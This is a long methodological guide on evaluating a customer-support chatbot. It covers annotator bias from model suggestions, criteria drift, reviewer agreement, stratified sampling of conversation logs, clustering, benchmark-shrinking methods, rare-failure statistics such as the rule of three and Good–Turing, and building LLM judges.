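The guide keeps the agent quiet at first because the agent's guesses can bias the reviewer, who may then miss failures that take product knowledge to recognize. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested a closely related concern in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The annotators applied labels from a fixed list to quotations from community discussions, with five people labeling each quotation. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

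Annotators who saw suggestions adopted enough of them to change the distribution of labels significantly. They mostly felt that they understood the task better, but they were no faster. On the main dataset, the unaided group averaged 54 seconds per annotation and the assisted groups 66 to 91, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about the quality of the suggestions. The models scored significantly higher when the experimenters judged them against the assisted labels. If a company lets an agent suggest labels and later uses those labels to check an automated grader, the grader's score could be inflated in the same way.

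These annotators were crowdworkers choosing from a list, and the models are now old. The head of support knows returns policy far better than a crowdworker knows New York's vaccination debates, so she might reject bad suggestions more often. But open coding has no fixed list of labels, which might make it harder for her to keep to her own view. Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment closer to her situation, in which Choi and colleagues found that analysts who saw a model's proposed topics ended up with different lists of topics from those who didn't.

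Some researchers have language models do the first round of coding. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) used five language models for the open coding, to avoid the biases and omissions of researchers' intuition. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, had more than 63,000 steps to examine, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and two people then checked each failed run. The two people agreed closely, perhaps partly because they started from the same draft.

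Models do detect things that people miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling speaker attributes, annotators saw the model's labels only after recording their own. The model's labels included several examples they had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. The shop could do the same by having the agent write notes on the first 30 traces and keeping them hidden until the reviewer has finished.

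#### What the agent can take over

hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) lets a model propose groupings after 30 to 50 traces of human notes, match new notes to existing groups and look for patterns in the labels. A person still has to check the groupings. In one of its examples, a model files "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as "login issues", although one is a stability problem and the other a matter of speed. The guide also keeps root causes for people, since a model may miss a bug that occurs only when users paste data from Excel.

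An agent saves the most work when it labels conversations at scale. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), people refined a set of categories by reviewing samples from each, and GPT-5.4 then applied the finished set to 16,118 records. On 100 records that experts had also labelled, its accuracy averaged 0.82. An agent that gets nearly one label in five wrong could still show the shop that invented rules are far more common than ignored handoffs, but small differences between its counts would mean little.

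### Criteria drift

While reading trace 6, the reviewer decides that "it has shipped" isn't much use without a tracking link. She then remembers that traces 1 and 3 had no link either. If she applies her new standard to them, the tracking-link count in the table's right-hand column rises from 1 to 3, although the bot hasn't changed.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this criteria drift. People need criteria to judge outputs, but they work out those criteria by judging outputs. The researchers observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes automatic checks for them and selects the checks that best match a user's grades. Nine practitioners who had built on language models each used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The default task was to judge how well GPT-3.5 had identified and described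 up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. The model was instructed not to extract hashtags, but it sometimes turned #Nike into "Nike", and one participant had to decide whether that was acceptable. Another gave bad grades to outputs they thought were fine, to be consistent with their earlier grades. One participant who had chosen criteria before grading anything said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

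Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs, and new outputs keep coming. Their study was too short to tell, and it involved nine people and essentially one task. Criteria also drift in longer projects. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), examining a model's mistakes across a large body of text led researchers to tighten their coding rules and correct some of the human labels they had been treating as the right answers.

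Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues found drift again in a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024). They asked five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users and five language models to write criteria for answers to nutrition or algebra questions after reading only the question, then revise those criteria after reading three answers. Some changes were clear improvements. When an answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, she added a rule excluding them. But the groups' criteria also converged on whatever the answers happened to contain, which is a reason to be wary of drift. For example, after reading an answer that opened with a verdict on whether a breakfast cereal was a good choice, a dietitian required answers to give a verdict immediately.

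Szymanski and colleagues therefore want experts to set detailed criteria before they see any output, but Husain and Shankar fear that a rubric at that stage will narrow reviewers' attention. The shop can address both concerns by having the reviewer write half a page on what the returns policy and good service require before she opens a trace. She puts the page away while making her free-form notes, then compares the two. If something on the page never came up in her notes, either the bot does it well or she has stopped noticing it.

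### One reviewer or several

The hamel.dev guide recommends that most small and medium-sized companies let one expert, whom it calls a "benevolent dictator", make the final decisions on quality. This avoids long arguments over labels and holds the bot to one consistent standard. The guide strongly advises against outsourcing the job, because outsiders lack unwritten knowledge about the product and the team loses the chance to learn from its own failures. Companies that work across several cultures or fields may need more than one reviewer.

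One reviewer's judgments are subjective, and they may also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 means perfect consistency. An individual's score out of ten had to move by about 4.4 points before the change could be distinguished from noise. The importance they gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria stayed much the same, so they seem to have applied the same priorities inconsistently. The shop's reviewer should be more consistent on most of her notes, because checking whether a refund exists is easier than judging a research idea. She can test this by mixing ten old traces into a later batch and comparing her new notes with the old ones.

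For agreement between people, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected if each person assigned the same number of passes and failures at random. Suppose two reviewers read 50 traces. Both pass 36, both fail 6, and they split on 8, with each passing 4 that the other fails. They agree on 84% of traces. But each passes 40 of the 50, so chance alone would produce agreement on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$, and kappa is only $0.16/0.32=0.5$.

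Agreement on whether an answer failed can be much higher than agreement on how it failed. In Beesetty's study, native speakers of the eleven languages almost always agreed with the classifying model about whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93). Their agreement on whether a wrong answer showed a particular kind of failure was barely better than chance (0.09). Two sets of human reviewers who shared a plain definition and an example reached 0.66 with each other. When the model received the same instructions, its agreement with the second set rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Most of the disagreement had come from the definition, so writing definitions down can help a team reduce it.

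A team with several reviewers can settle disagreements the same way it tests pass rules: reviewers mark the same traces separately, then rewrite any rule that led to different marks. The guide also recommends relabeling the affected traces and having the expert decide any case still in dispute and record the reason. An agent can serve as an additional reader but doesn't replace this check. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) used a language model as its second reviewer and reported kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 as human-model agreement. It used another person for a separate check of agreement between humans.

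Reviewers can have a high kappa and still all miss the same problem. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), three people described what went wrong in each of 200 failed runs before seeing the list of failure types, and the researchers then checked how well the list covered the descriptions. The shop could look for gaps in a similar way by giving 20 traces to someone from the returns desk without showing them the table of failures. If that person's notes include a problem that fits no row, the shop should add one, even if the head of support hadn't noticed the problem. The two of them don't have to agree to find failures, and they need a shared definition only when the shop starts comparing counts from month to month.

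### Traces that contain personal data

The shop's traces contain names, addresses and purchases, and customers sometimes type card numbers into the chat. The hamel.dev guide says that nothing replaces looking at real interactions, and it ranks the options for a team that can't freely look at them.

The best source is real conversations that the team has permission to inspect, from customers who agree to share them or from test users. Even a small set helps, although customers who consent may differ from those who don't, and test users don't have a real problem to solve, such as a broken kettle. The permission also has to cover the coding agent if its model runs on another company's servers.

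Failing that, people who already have authorised access can review conversations as part of their normal work. The guide's example is a medical research assistant that shows a clinician the evidence for each claim, so the clinician can correct a specific mistake while using the product. At the shop, staff who take over a conversation from the bot already see the customer's order. A button for marking the bot's last wrong statement would let them record the mistake as they correct it, though the same limits apply to what the shop may store and share.

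The next option is to redact. The software has to remove information that the shop may not keep before it writes the log, and somebody should check the result, because redaction tools miss things. Redaction can also hide the failure. In trace 3, the bot asks for an order number that the customer has already given. If the software blanks out every number, the reviewer can't tell whether the first one was an order number or a phone number. Replacing the order number with the same invented one wherever it appears keeps the failure visible. Refund decisions depend on the thirty-day window, which the software can preserve by moving every date in a trace by the same number of days.

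Synthetic conversations, with the weaknesses already described, come last in the guide's ranking.

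## Choosing a small representative set and estimating what it misses

Once the shop has decided which traces its staff may read, someone has to pick perhaps 100 of the week's 10,000. The shop wants to learn how the bot fails and how often. One batch rarely serves both aims well, because a batch full of failures helps staff describe them but makes them look more common than they are.

### Five ways to draw from the logs

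hamel.dev's guide compares five ways of choosing traces, ordered from the most exploratory to the most targeted. At the shop they might work like this:

| Method | What the shop does | Likely finds | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Gives every conversation the same chance | Common failures, including unforeseen ones | Rare requests |
| Clustering | Groups similar conversations and reads a few from each group | Unusual requests, such as a gift card that won't load | Failures that look like successes in the text |
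| Extreme values | Reads the longest or slowest conversations, or those with the most tool calls | Loops, repeated questions, retried tools | Short, confident, wrong answers |
| Classifier | Has a model flag probable failures | More examples of known failures | Failures of a kind the model doesn't know |
| Feedback | Reads conversations that customers rated badly | Failures that annoy people | Failures that customers don't notice |

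The first 100 conversations on Monday morning probably include too many about parcels that failed to arrive over the weekend, so they aren't a random sample. A sample also isn't random if the logging software drops customers who left after one message.

Some evidence supports reading extreme cases. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites Majgaonkar and colleagues, who compared coding agents' runs and found that longer and more variable runs were often associated with failure. But a support conversation may be long just because the customer has five questions, and a short reply can contain an error, as when the bot invented a 24-hour wait for gift cards.

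Only a small share of conversations get feedback. Sunday, the lawn-care company in *Tame Complexity By Scoping LLM Evals*, had a feedback rate of 8–10%. At that rate, the shop would have ratings for 800 to 1,000 conversations a week, including those from satisfied customers, and none for the other 9,000 or so.

For rare failures, the hamel.dev guide recommends a targeted search. The shop could look for traces in which the refund tool returned an error and the bot's next reply contains the word "refund". This would find most of the week's false confirmations, while 100 random traces might contain none. But somebody has to know about a failure before they can search for it, so the guide also recommends including some random traces in every batch.

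### How clustering works

Clustering doesn't need a list of topics drawn up in advance. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A procedure called k-means then sorts these points into $k$ groups. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each round lowers the total squared distance between the points $x_i$ and the centres $\mu_{c(i)}$ of their groups, or leaves it unchanged:

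$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

The analyst chooses $k$, and a different choice gives different groups.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built on this method to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. It has four main stages:

1. Clio extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns. Ordinary code can count the turns, while a language model writes the description of the topic.
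2. It embeds one of the written facets and groups the conversations with k-means.
3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary that leave out private details.
4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad categories above thousands of narrow ones.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real chats may be harder to sort. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so the shop could probably process a week's logs for about $5.

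The choice of facet determines which conversations are grouped together. If the shop clusters by the customer's request, the kettle refund that never went through will be in the same cluster as refunds that did. A facet such as "what the bot did after a tool returned an error" might separate them. Comparing two measurements within each cluster can also help. Tamkin and colleagues compared a model's ratings of how concerning the conversations in a cluster were with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged them. They found mismatches, including one where the classifiers were flagging combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons as harmful. The shop could similarly look for clusters with few complaints but many failed tool calls.

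Clusters can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. This turned out to be coordinated abuse, although no individual conversation broke the rules. At the shop, thirty customers asking about the same discount code would suggest that the discount code is faulty.

Clio handles rare requests poorly. To protect privacy, it discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. In one week of the shop's logs, that minimum would remove every cluster below 0.5% of traffic, probably including most of the "anything else" group. Anthropic disables the cut-off for safety investigations, and the shop could do the same for traces its staff may read. Even then, k-means assigns every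 request to a group, so a unique request usually ends up with conversations it barely resembles. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviours and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Suppose the failure rates assumed earlier were the shop's first guesses, and the bot actually fails in 4% of order-status conversations, 10% of returns, 20% of billing and 40% of "anything else". Weighted by traffic, the overall failure rate is 8.9%, or 890 conversations a week. A random sample of 100 would contain about nine failures, which is not many to learn from.

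The shop could instead flag 500 suspicious conversations, such as those with retried tool calls or a bad rating, and read 50 of them along with 50 of the other 9,500. Suppose 30 of the flagged conversations and 3 of the others are failures. The reviewer has 33 failures to study, but 33% isn't an estimate of the bot's failure rate, because flagged conversations make up half of the sample and only 5% of the traffic.

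The shop can correct for this because it knows each conversation's chance of selection. Each flagged conversation had a 1 in 10 chance, so each failure among them represents 10 failures. The others had a 1 in 190 chance, so each failure among them represents 190. The estimate is $30\times10+3\times190=870$ failures a week, or 8.7%. The standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for 100 conversations drawn at random from the whole week. The estimate is slightly less precise, but the shop gets more than three times as many failures to read.

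This works only if the reviewer draws at random within each pile. If an agent picks the 50 most interesting conversations, nobody knows how likely the others were to be picked, so no weighting can correct the estimate. The shop can still use those 50 to find failures, but it should keep them separate from its representative set, the small set whose weighted scores represent live traffic.

Scores on logged conversations measure the old bot, so the shop tests a new version by running it on customers' logged opening messages and grading what it does.

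### Weighting groups by their share of traffic

Dividing traffic into groups and sampling each one at random is called stratified sampling. If $W_g$ is group $g$'s share of traffic and $\hat f_g$ the failure rate among the $n_g$ conversations sampled from it, the estimated overall failure rate and its variance are

$$\hat F=\sum_g W_g\hat f_g,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat F)=\sum_g W_g^2\,\frac{f_g(1-f_g)}{n_g}$$

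The standard error is the square root of the variance. (The formula ignores a small correction for drawing from a finite pool, which hardly matters when the shop reads 100 conversations out of 10,000.)

If the shop takes 25 conversations from each group and forgets the weights, it should expect a failure rate of 18.5%, the plain average of 4, 10, 20 and 40. That is more than twice the true rate. With the weights, the expected value is $0.6\times4+0.25\times10+0.1\times20+0.05\times40=8.9\%$. The shop could divide its 100 conversations in several ways:

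| Design | Order status / returns / billing / anything else | Standard error, all traffic | Standard error, "anything else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, weighted | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 2.9 points | 9.8 points |
| Random | About 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 | 2.8 points | About 22 points |
| Proportional groups | Exactly 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 | 2.7 points | 22 points |
| Neyman allocation | 46 / 29 / 16 / 9 | 2.6 points | 16 points |

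Neyman allocation samples conversations from each group in proportion to $W_g\sqrt{f_g(1-f_g)}$, so it takes more from groups that are large or whose results vary a lot. It gives the smallest standard error, but it depends on the failure rates, which the shop would have to estimate from an earlier batch.

The differences in the third column are small, so the shop should probably choose based on what it wants to know about each group. Equal groups barely reduce overall precision, and they measure the "anything else" group more than twice as well. Sample size matters far more than the design. The shop would need about 810 random conversations to bring the overall standard error down to one point.

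*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly modest gains on a benchmark of academic questions. Proportional allocation reduced the squared error to 91% of that of plain random sampling, and ideal Neyman allocation reduced it to 83%. The formulas give 91% and 82% for the shop's figures.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the weighted estimate is unbiased for any division into groups and any allocation that takes at least one item from each. Within a group, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the sample's average equals the group's average in expectation, and the weighted sum then equals the overall average in expectation. A shop can therefore sort conversations by topic with an imperfect classifier. If some billing questions end up under returns, the overall estimate is still unbiased, as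 long as the shop calculates the traffic shares from the same labels.

### Shrinking a benchmark to a few items

Researchers who run large public benchmarks have tried to improve on sampling by choosing items deliberately. *Anchor Points* (2023) starts from the observation that language models make highly correlated predictions on many pairs of questions. If nearly every model that gets question 12 right also gets question 80 right, there is little point in asking both.

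Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, adapted this idea. They described each question by a list of which earlier models had answered it correctly, grouped the lists with k-means, and kept the question closest to each centre. Each kept question, or anchor point, counts in proportion to the size of its group. A second version uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model $l$ a set of abilities $\theta_l$, and each question $i$ a set of demands $\alpha_i$ and a difficulty $\beta_i$:

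$$P(\text{model } l \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^{\top}\theta_l+\beta_i)}$$

A new model answers only the kept questions. The evaluator estimates $\theta_l$ from those answers and uses the formula to predict the model's results on the rest. With 100 questions kept from the roughly 14,000 in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the average error was under two percentage points.

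#### The critiques

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Every method could see a new model's answers to only 50 questions and had to estimate its full score. In one experiment the new models came from the same pool as the earlier ones. In another, the earlier models were the worst half and the new ones the best 30%. The average errors, in percentage points, included these:

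| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models better than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample plus AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When new models were similar to earlier ones, a regression using randomly chosen questions did better than methods that chose questions carefully. Learning how scores on a few questions relate to the full score helped, while the choice of questions mattered little. But when the new models were better than any the regression had learned from, its error was nearly three times that of the plain average. AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) remained accurate because it uses earlier models only to predict the new model's answers, then corrects the prediction using the errors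 on the sampled questions.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a plain random sample of twice as many questions. Their averages support this for better models, where a plain sample of 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 had 4.0. They don't quite support it for similar models, where regression on 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points and a plain sample of 100 had 3.3.

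Ling, Zhong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 70 benchmarks in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (November 2026). On the ten benchmarks for agents, random sampling had an average error of 6.1 points across several sample sizes, compared with 6.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 8.3 for anchor points. The weakness of random sampling is an occasional large error. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so an unusually hard sample lowers all their scores, and testing more models doesn't average this out. This matters less when the shop compares two versions of its bot on the same conversations, because a hard sample lowers both scores.

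The proposed remedy, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average over a larger pool. This lowered the error on the agent benchmarks to 5.4 points.

#### Do these methods suit a single product?

These methods mostly don't carry over to the shop's bot. Maia Polo and colleagues assume access to many models' results on the whole benchmark, which are free to download for popular benchmarks. Nobody publishes such results for the shop's conversations. The shop could run its last five versions on a large pool of conversations and grade every reply, but five pass-or-fail grades can form only 32 patterns. Most conversations would pass on all five versions, so k-means would have little to distinguish them by.

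More refined methods still need results from earlier models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions that predict the full score without repeating one another. Their method beat its competitors when it had results from 30 or 50 earlier models, but performed poorly with very few. The shop also usually tests a new version because it hopes for an improvement, and Zhang and colleagues found that most methods failed in that case. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that anchor points can be unreliable for a model specialised in one domain, such as a support bot.

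Methods that work without earlier scores look more promising. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) selects items from the prompts alone, and the *Trajectory-Aware* paper selects them by embedding records of what coding agents did. The shop could also adapt BestRand by replacing the scores from cheap models with facts it already has about every conversation, such as topic, length and whether a person took over. It would then keep the random subset that best matches the whole week on those facts. The benefit depends on how well they predict failure. If they explain 20% of the variance, the standard error for 100 conversations could fall from 2.8 points to about 2.5 at best.

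Active testing also needs little history. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, showed that a cheap substitute model, which can be smaller than the model under test, can decide which items people should label. Liu and colleagues have the substitute answer each question ten times and group the answers by meaning. If $q_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

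$$SE=-\sum_c q_c\log q_c$$

The score is zero when all ten answers agree and grows as they diverge. The method sorts questions into five groups by this score and takes more from groups where the answers disagree. On average, it needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. All the questions had answers that software could check, and Liu and colleagues leave open-ended replies as an unsolved problem.

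For the shop, a reduction of that size would mean reading 77 conversations instead of 100, after generating ten replies to every opening in the pool. The substitute model could also give the same wrong answer every time, such as a made-up hygiene rule for headphones. The method would then classify those questions as easy and sample fewer of them. The weights would still keep the estimate unbiased, but its variance would be larger than expected. Reading another 25 random conversations seems simpler than using this method.

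### What an absence from 100 traces rules out

Suppose the reviewer reads 100 random traces and never sees the bot reveal another customer's address. If the bot does this in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of missing it in $n$ random traces is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure in 1% of conversations, which is 100 a week at this shop, the chance of missing it in 100 traces is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

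To get an upper limit, find the $p$ at which the chance of seeing nothing falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean traces, the failure could still occur in up to about 3% of conversations, or 300 a week. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean traces, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

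The rule holds only if the reviewer recognises the failure whenever it appears. If she notices it only 80% of the time, the limit after 100 traces rises to 3.7%. For severe failures, searching the logs directly or writing test cases that try to provoke them makes more sense, since a reviewer would have to read thousands of randomly chosen traces to get much reassurance.

The limit also applies to a single failure that the shop has in mind, but many different rare failures can together exceed it. If there are 20 kinds of failure and each affects a separate 0.5% of conversations, a random sample of 100 will miss about 12 kinds on average, which together affect about 6% of traffic.

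### The Good–Turing estimate

The number of kinds that appear exactly once in a sample can be used to estimate how much the sample has missed. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

Suppose customers make many kinds of request, and kind $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of traffic. After $n$ random conversations, the chance that kind $k$ hasn't appeared is $(1-p_k)^n$. The expected share of traffic belonging to unseen kinds is therefore

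$$E[\text{unseen share after } n]=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n$$

Now consider $n+1$ conversations and count the kinds that appear exactly once. For kind $k$, the single appearance can fall in any of $n+1$ places, with probability $p_k$, and the other $n$ conversations must be of other kinds. The expected number of such kinds is

$$E[f_1]=\sum_k (n+1)\,p_k(1-p_k)^n$$

Dividing by $n+1$ gives the first sum exactly. *Forking* (2026) uses the same identity to estimate how often a language model will produce new continuations of a text. In practice, people divide the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the sample size. If 12 kinds of request each appear once in 100 random traces, about 12% of traffic belongs to kinds the shop hasn't seen.

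You can also see this without the algebra. If a given trace had arrived last, it would have been new to the reviewer only if none of the other 99 was of the same kind, which is true for 12 of the 100 traces.

For the shop, 12% is 1,200 conversations a week. The estimate doesn't show how many kinds of request these contain or whether the bot handles them badly. Many may be small variations that the bot answers well.

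The figure is also rough. The number of one-off kinds would vary by three or four between samples of 100, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 19%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guaranteed limit on the error, from McAllester and Ortiz, that holds for any distribution of kinds. At 95% confidence, the limit is 52 percentage points for 100 conversations, which is useless, and five points for 10,000.

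Because a trace can contain several kinds of failure, the same calculation gives the expected number of new kinds in the next trace. If four kinds of failure each appear in only one of 100 random traces, the reviewer should expect about one new kind for every 25 further traces.

The result depends on how finely she divides the kinds of failure. In the ten traces described earlier, the bot invented four different rules. These add four kinds seen only once if she counts each rule separately, but none if she groups them as one kind because they need the same fix.

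#### Uses in software testing and elsewhere

The best-developed application is in software testing. *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", borrows statistics that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet caught. It treats each new behaviour of a program as a species and each test input as a catch. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour. If no test has exposed an error, the same figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, because an error would be a new behaviour.

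This suits software that generates its own random inputs, because the tester can produce huge numbers of them from a known process. The resulting figure applies to inputs from that process, but customers may type quite different things.

Few studies seem to have applied this idea to chatbots. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses it to estimate how much of a machine-learning system's working environment lacks enough examples, but its application is sensors on small devices. It notes that few people have explicitly connected such estimates to deployment risks. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems language models know, which measures knowledge rather than failures in front of customers. The mathematics carries over to support conversations, but little has been published on how well the estimate works for them.

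### Why hand-picked samples can't show saturation

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate assume that each trace is an independent random draw from the traffic. Error analysis with an agent breaks this assumption by design, because it first gathers a varied pool of traces and then searches for more examples of known failures.

These two stages distort the Good–Turing estimate in opposite directions, even though the traffic stays the same. If the agent sorts the logs into 100 clusters and takes one conversation from each, almost every kind of request will appear only once, and the formula will estimate that nearly all traffic belongs to unseen kinds. When the agent later finds a second example of each failure, those kinds no longer appear only once, and the estimate drops towards zero.

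The rule of three fails for the same reason. A hundred traces chosen because they involve refunds give almost no evidence about billing, even if none of them contains a failure.

Equal groups don't cause this problem if the shop samples at random within each group and knows each group's share of traffic. It can count the kinds of request that appear only once in each group's sample, then weight the results by traffic share. Suppose the 25 traces per group contain 1 such kind in order status, 2 in returns, 4 in billing and 15 in "anything else". The estimated unseen shares are 4%, 8%, 16% and 60% of traffic in those groups, and 9% of traffic overall. This works for kinds of request that belong to a single group. A kind of failure that crosses groups could look new in billing when the reviewer has already seen it in returns.

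Saturation is still a reasonable signal to stop a round of reading. But when an agent has picked the traces, saturation shows only that this way of picking has stopped turning up anything new. For example, an agent that clusters by topic may never pick a trace with a failure that depends on a slow tool, and the reviewer will reach saturation without seeing that failure.

Even with random traces, a final run with no new kinds is weaker evidence than it looks. Twenty traces in a row without a new kind would normally put the share of traces containing one below about 14%. But a reviewer who reads until she gets such a run will eventually get one by luck, even if the share is higher.

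She can avoid this by choosing the size of a final check beforehand. Once she thinks she has finished, she draws 60 fresh traces at random from the whole week and reads them all. If none contains a new kind of failure, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of that week's conversations do, though that could still be nearly 500 conversations.

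## Graders, LLM judges and the correction of their errors

The head of support can read 60 traces in about a day, but she can't do that after every change to the bot, and she will never read all 10,000 of each week's conversations. The shop needs automatic graders for most of that work and needs to know how often they are wrong.

### Code, judges and people

Anthropic recommends code wherever a fixed rule can decide the question, a language model where it can't, and people mainly to check the other graders. Code is fast and cheap, and it returns the same verdict every time. According to hamel.dev's guide, a code check needs no human labels, only a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail for each condition. An LLM judge is a language model that reads part or all of a trace along with written criteria and returns a verdict. It can grade free text, but it costs more than code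 and its verdict may change between runs. People are slow and expensive, but their labels are needed to check whether an LLM judge works.

The five kinds of failure in the shop's ten traces call for a mixture:

| Kind of failure | Grader |
|---|---|
| Claims an action that did not happen | A judge decides whether the reply claims a refund or cancellation, and code looks for it in the database |
| Gives no tracking link | Code searches replies about shipped orders for a link |
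| Asks for information the customer has already given | A judge reads the chat up to the question |
| States a rule found in no document | A judge compares the reply with the retrieved documents |
| Ignores a request for a person | A judge decides whether the customer asked for one, and code checks for a handoff |

Code-based graders mostly err by being too strict. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing research results, the model first scored 42%, partly because a grader that expected "96.124991…" rejected "96.12". After the team fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive software setup, it scored 95%. Anthropic also advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't think of.

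As with test cases, hamel.dev's guide recommends fixing obvious gaps in the prompt first and building a judge only for failures that persist.

### Pass/fail or a scale

The guide recommends pass/fail verdicts over scores from 1 to 5. Reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and they tend to choose middle scores to avoid deciding. The guide also argues that scales need larger samples to detect a difference, but that depends on the reviewers. A scale provides more information per conversation if reviewers use it consistently, though in practice they often don't.

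Anthropic wants graders to give partial credit, because a bot that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. This seems to conflict with pass/fail grading, but several pass/fail checks together can give partial credit. The shop could check separately whether the bot found the right order, applied the right policy and issued the refund, and report how many checks each conversation passed.

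Pass/fail judges are also easier to validate. Their errors can be described with two numbers, sensitivity (the share of real failures the judge flags) and specificity (the share of good cases it passes). With a five-point scale, the team would have to estimate how often each true grade receives each score, which takes 20 numbers and many more labels.

*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer Lowe's that evaluates about 50,000 chatbot records a day. Its judge gives scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Four people labelled 12,980 records to check the judge, which did well at sorting conversations by topic, with an F1 score (combining precision and recall) of 0.93. But the paper doesn't report how well the judge's quality scores agree with people's.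 A rise in the truthfulness score from 3.9 to 4.2 could therefore reflect better answers or a quirk of the judge.

### One judge for each kind of failure

The hamel.dev guide says the most common mistake with judges is to make one judge look for too many kinds of error. Anthropic likewise recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing. Luo and Gao describe the same design at Meta. Each judge returns a yes or no with its reasoning, and separate logical rules combine the verdicts. Meta can then change the definition of a successful conversation without altering any judge.

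Separate judges can also receive different evidence. A judge that checks for invented rules needs the reply and the retrieved documents, while one that checks for repeated questions needs the whole chat but no documents. Irrelevant material can make a judge worse, so the guide suggests removing one piece of evidence at a time and checking whether agreement with human labels drops.

However, false alarms accumulate across judges. If each of five judges passes 95% of good cases and their errors are independent, 23% of flawless conversations will be flagged by at least one judge. A company that reports the share of conversations passing every check would therefore report 77% even if the bot never made a mistake.

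### Checking a judge against an expert

A trusted expert labels the 100 to 200 examples that hamel.dev's guide calls for per kind of failure, and the team divides them into three sets:

1. The training set, 10–20% of the examples, supplies sample verdicts for the judge's prompt.
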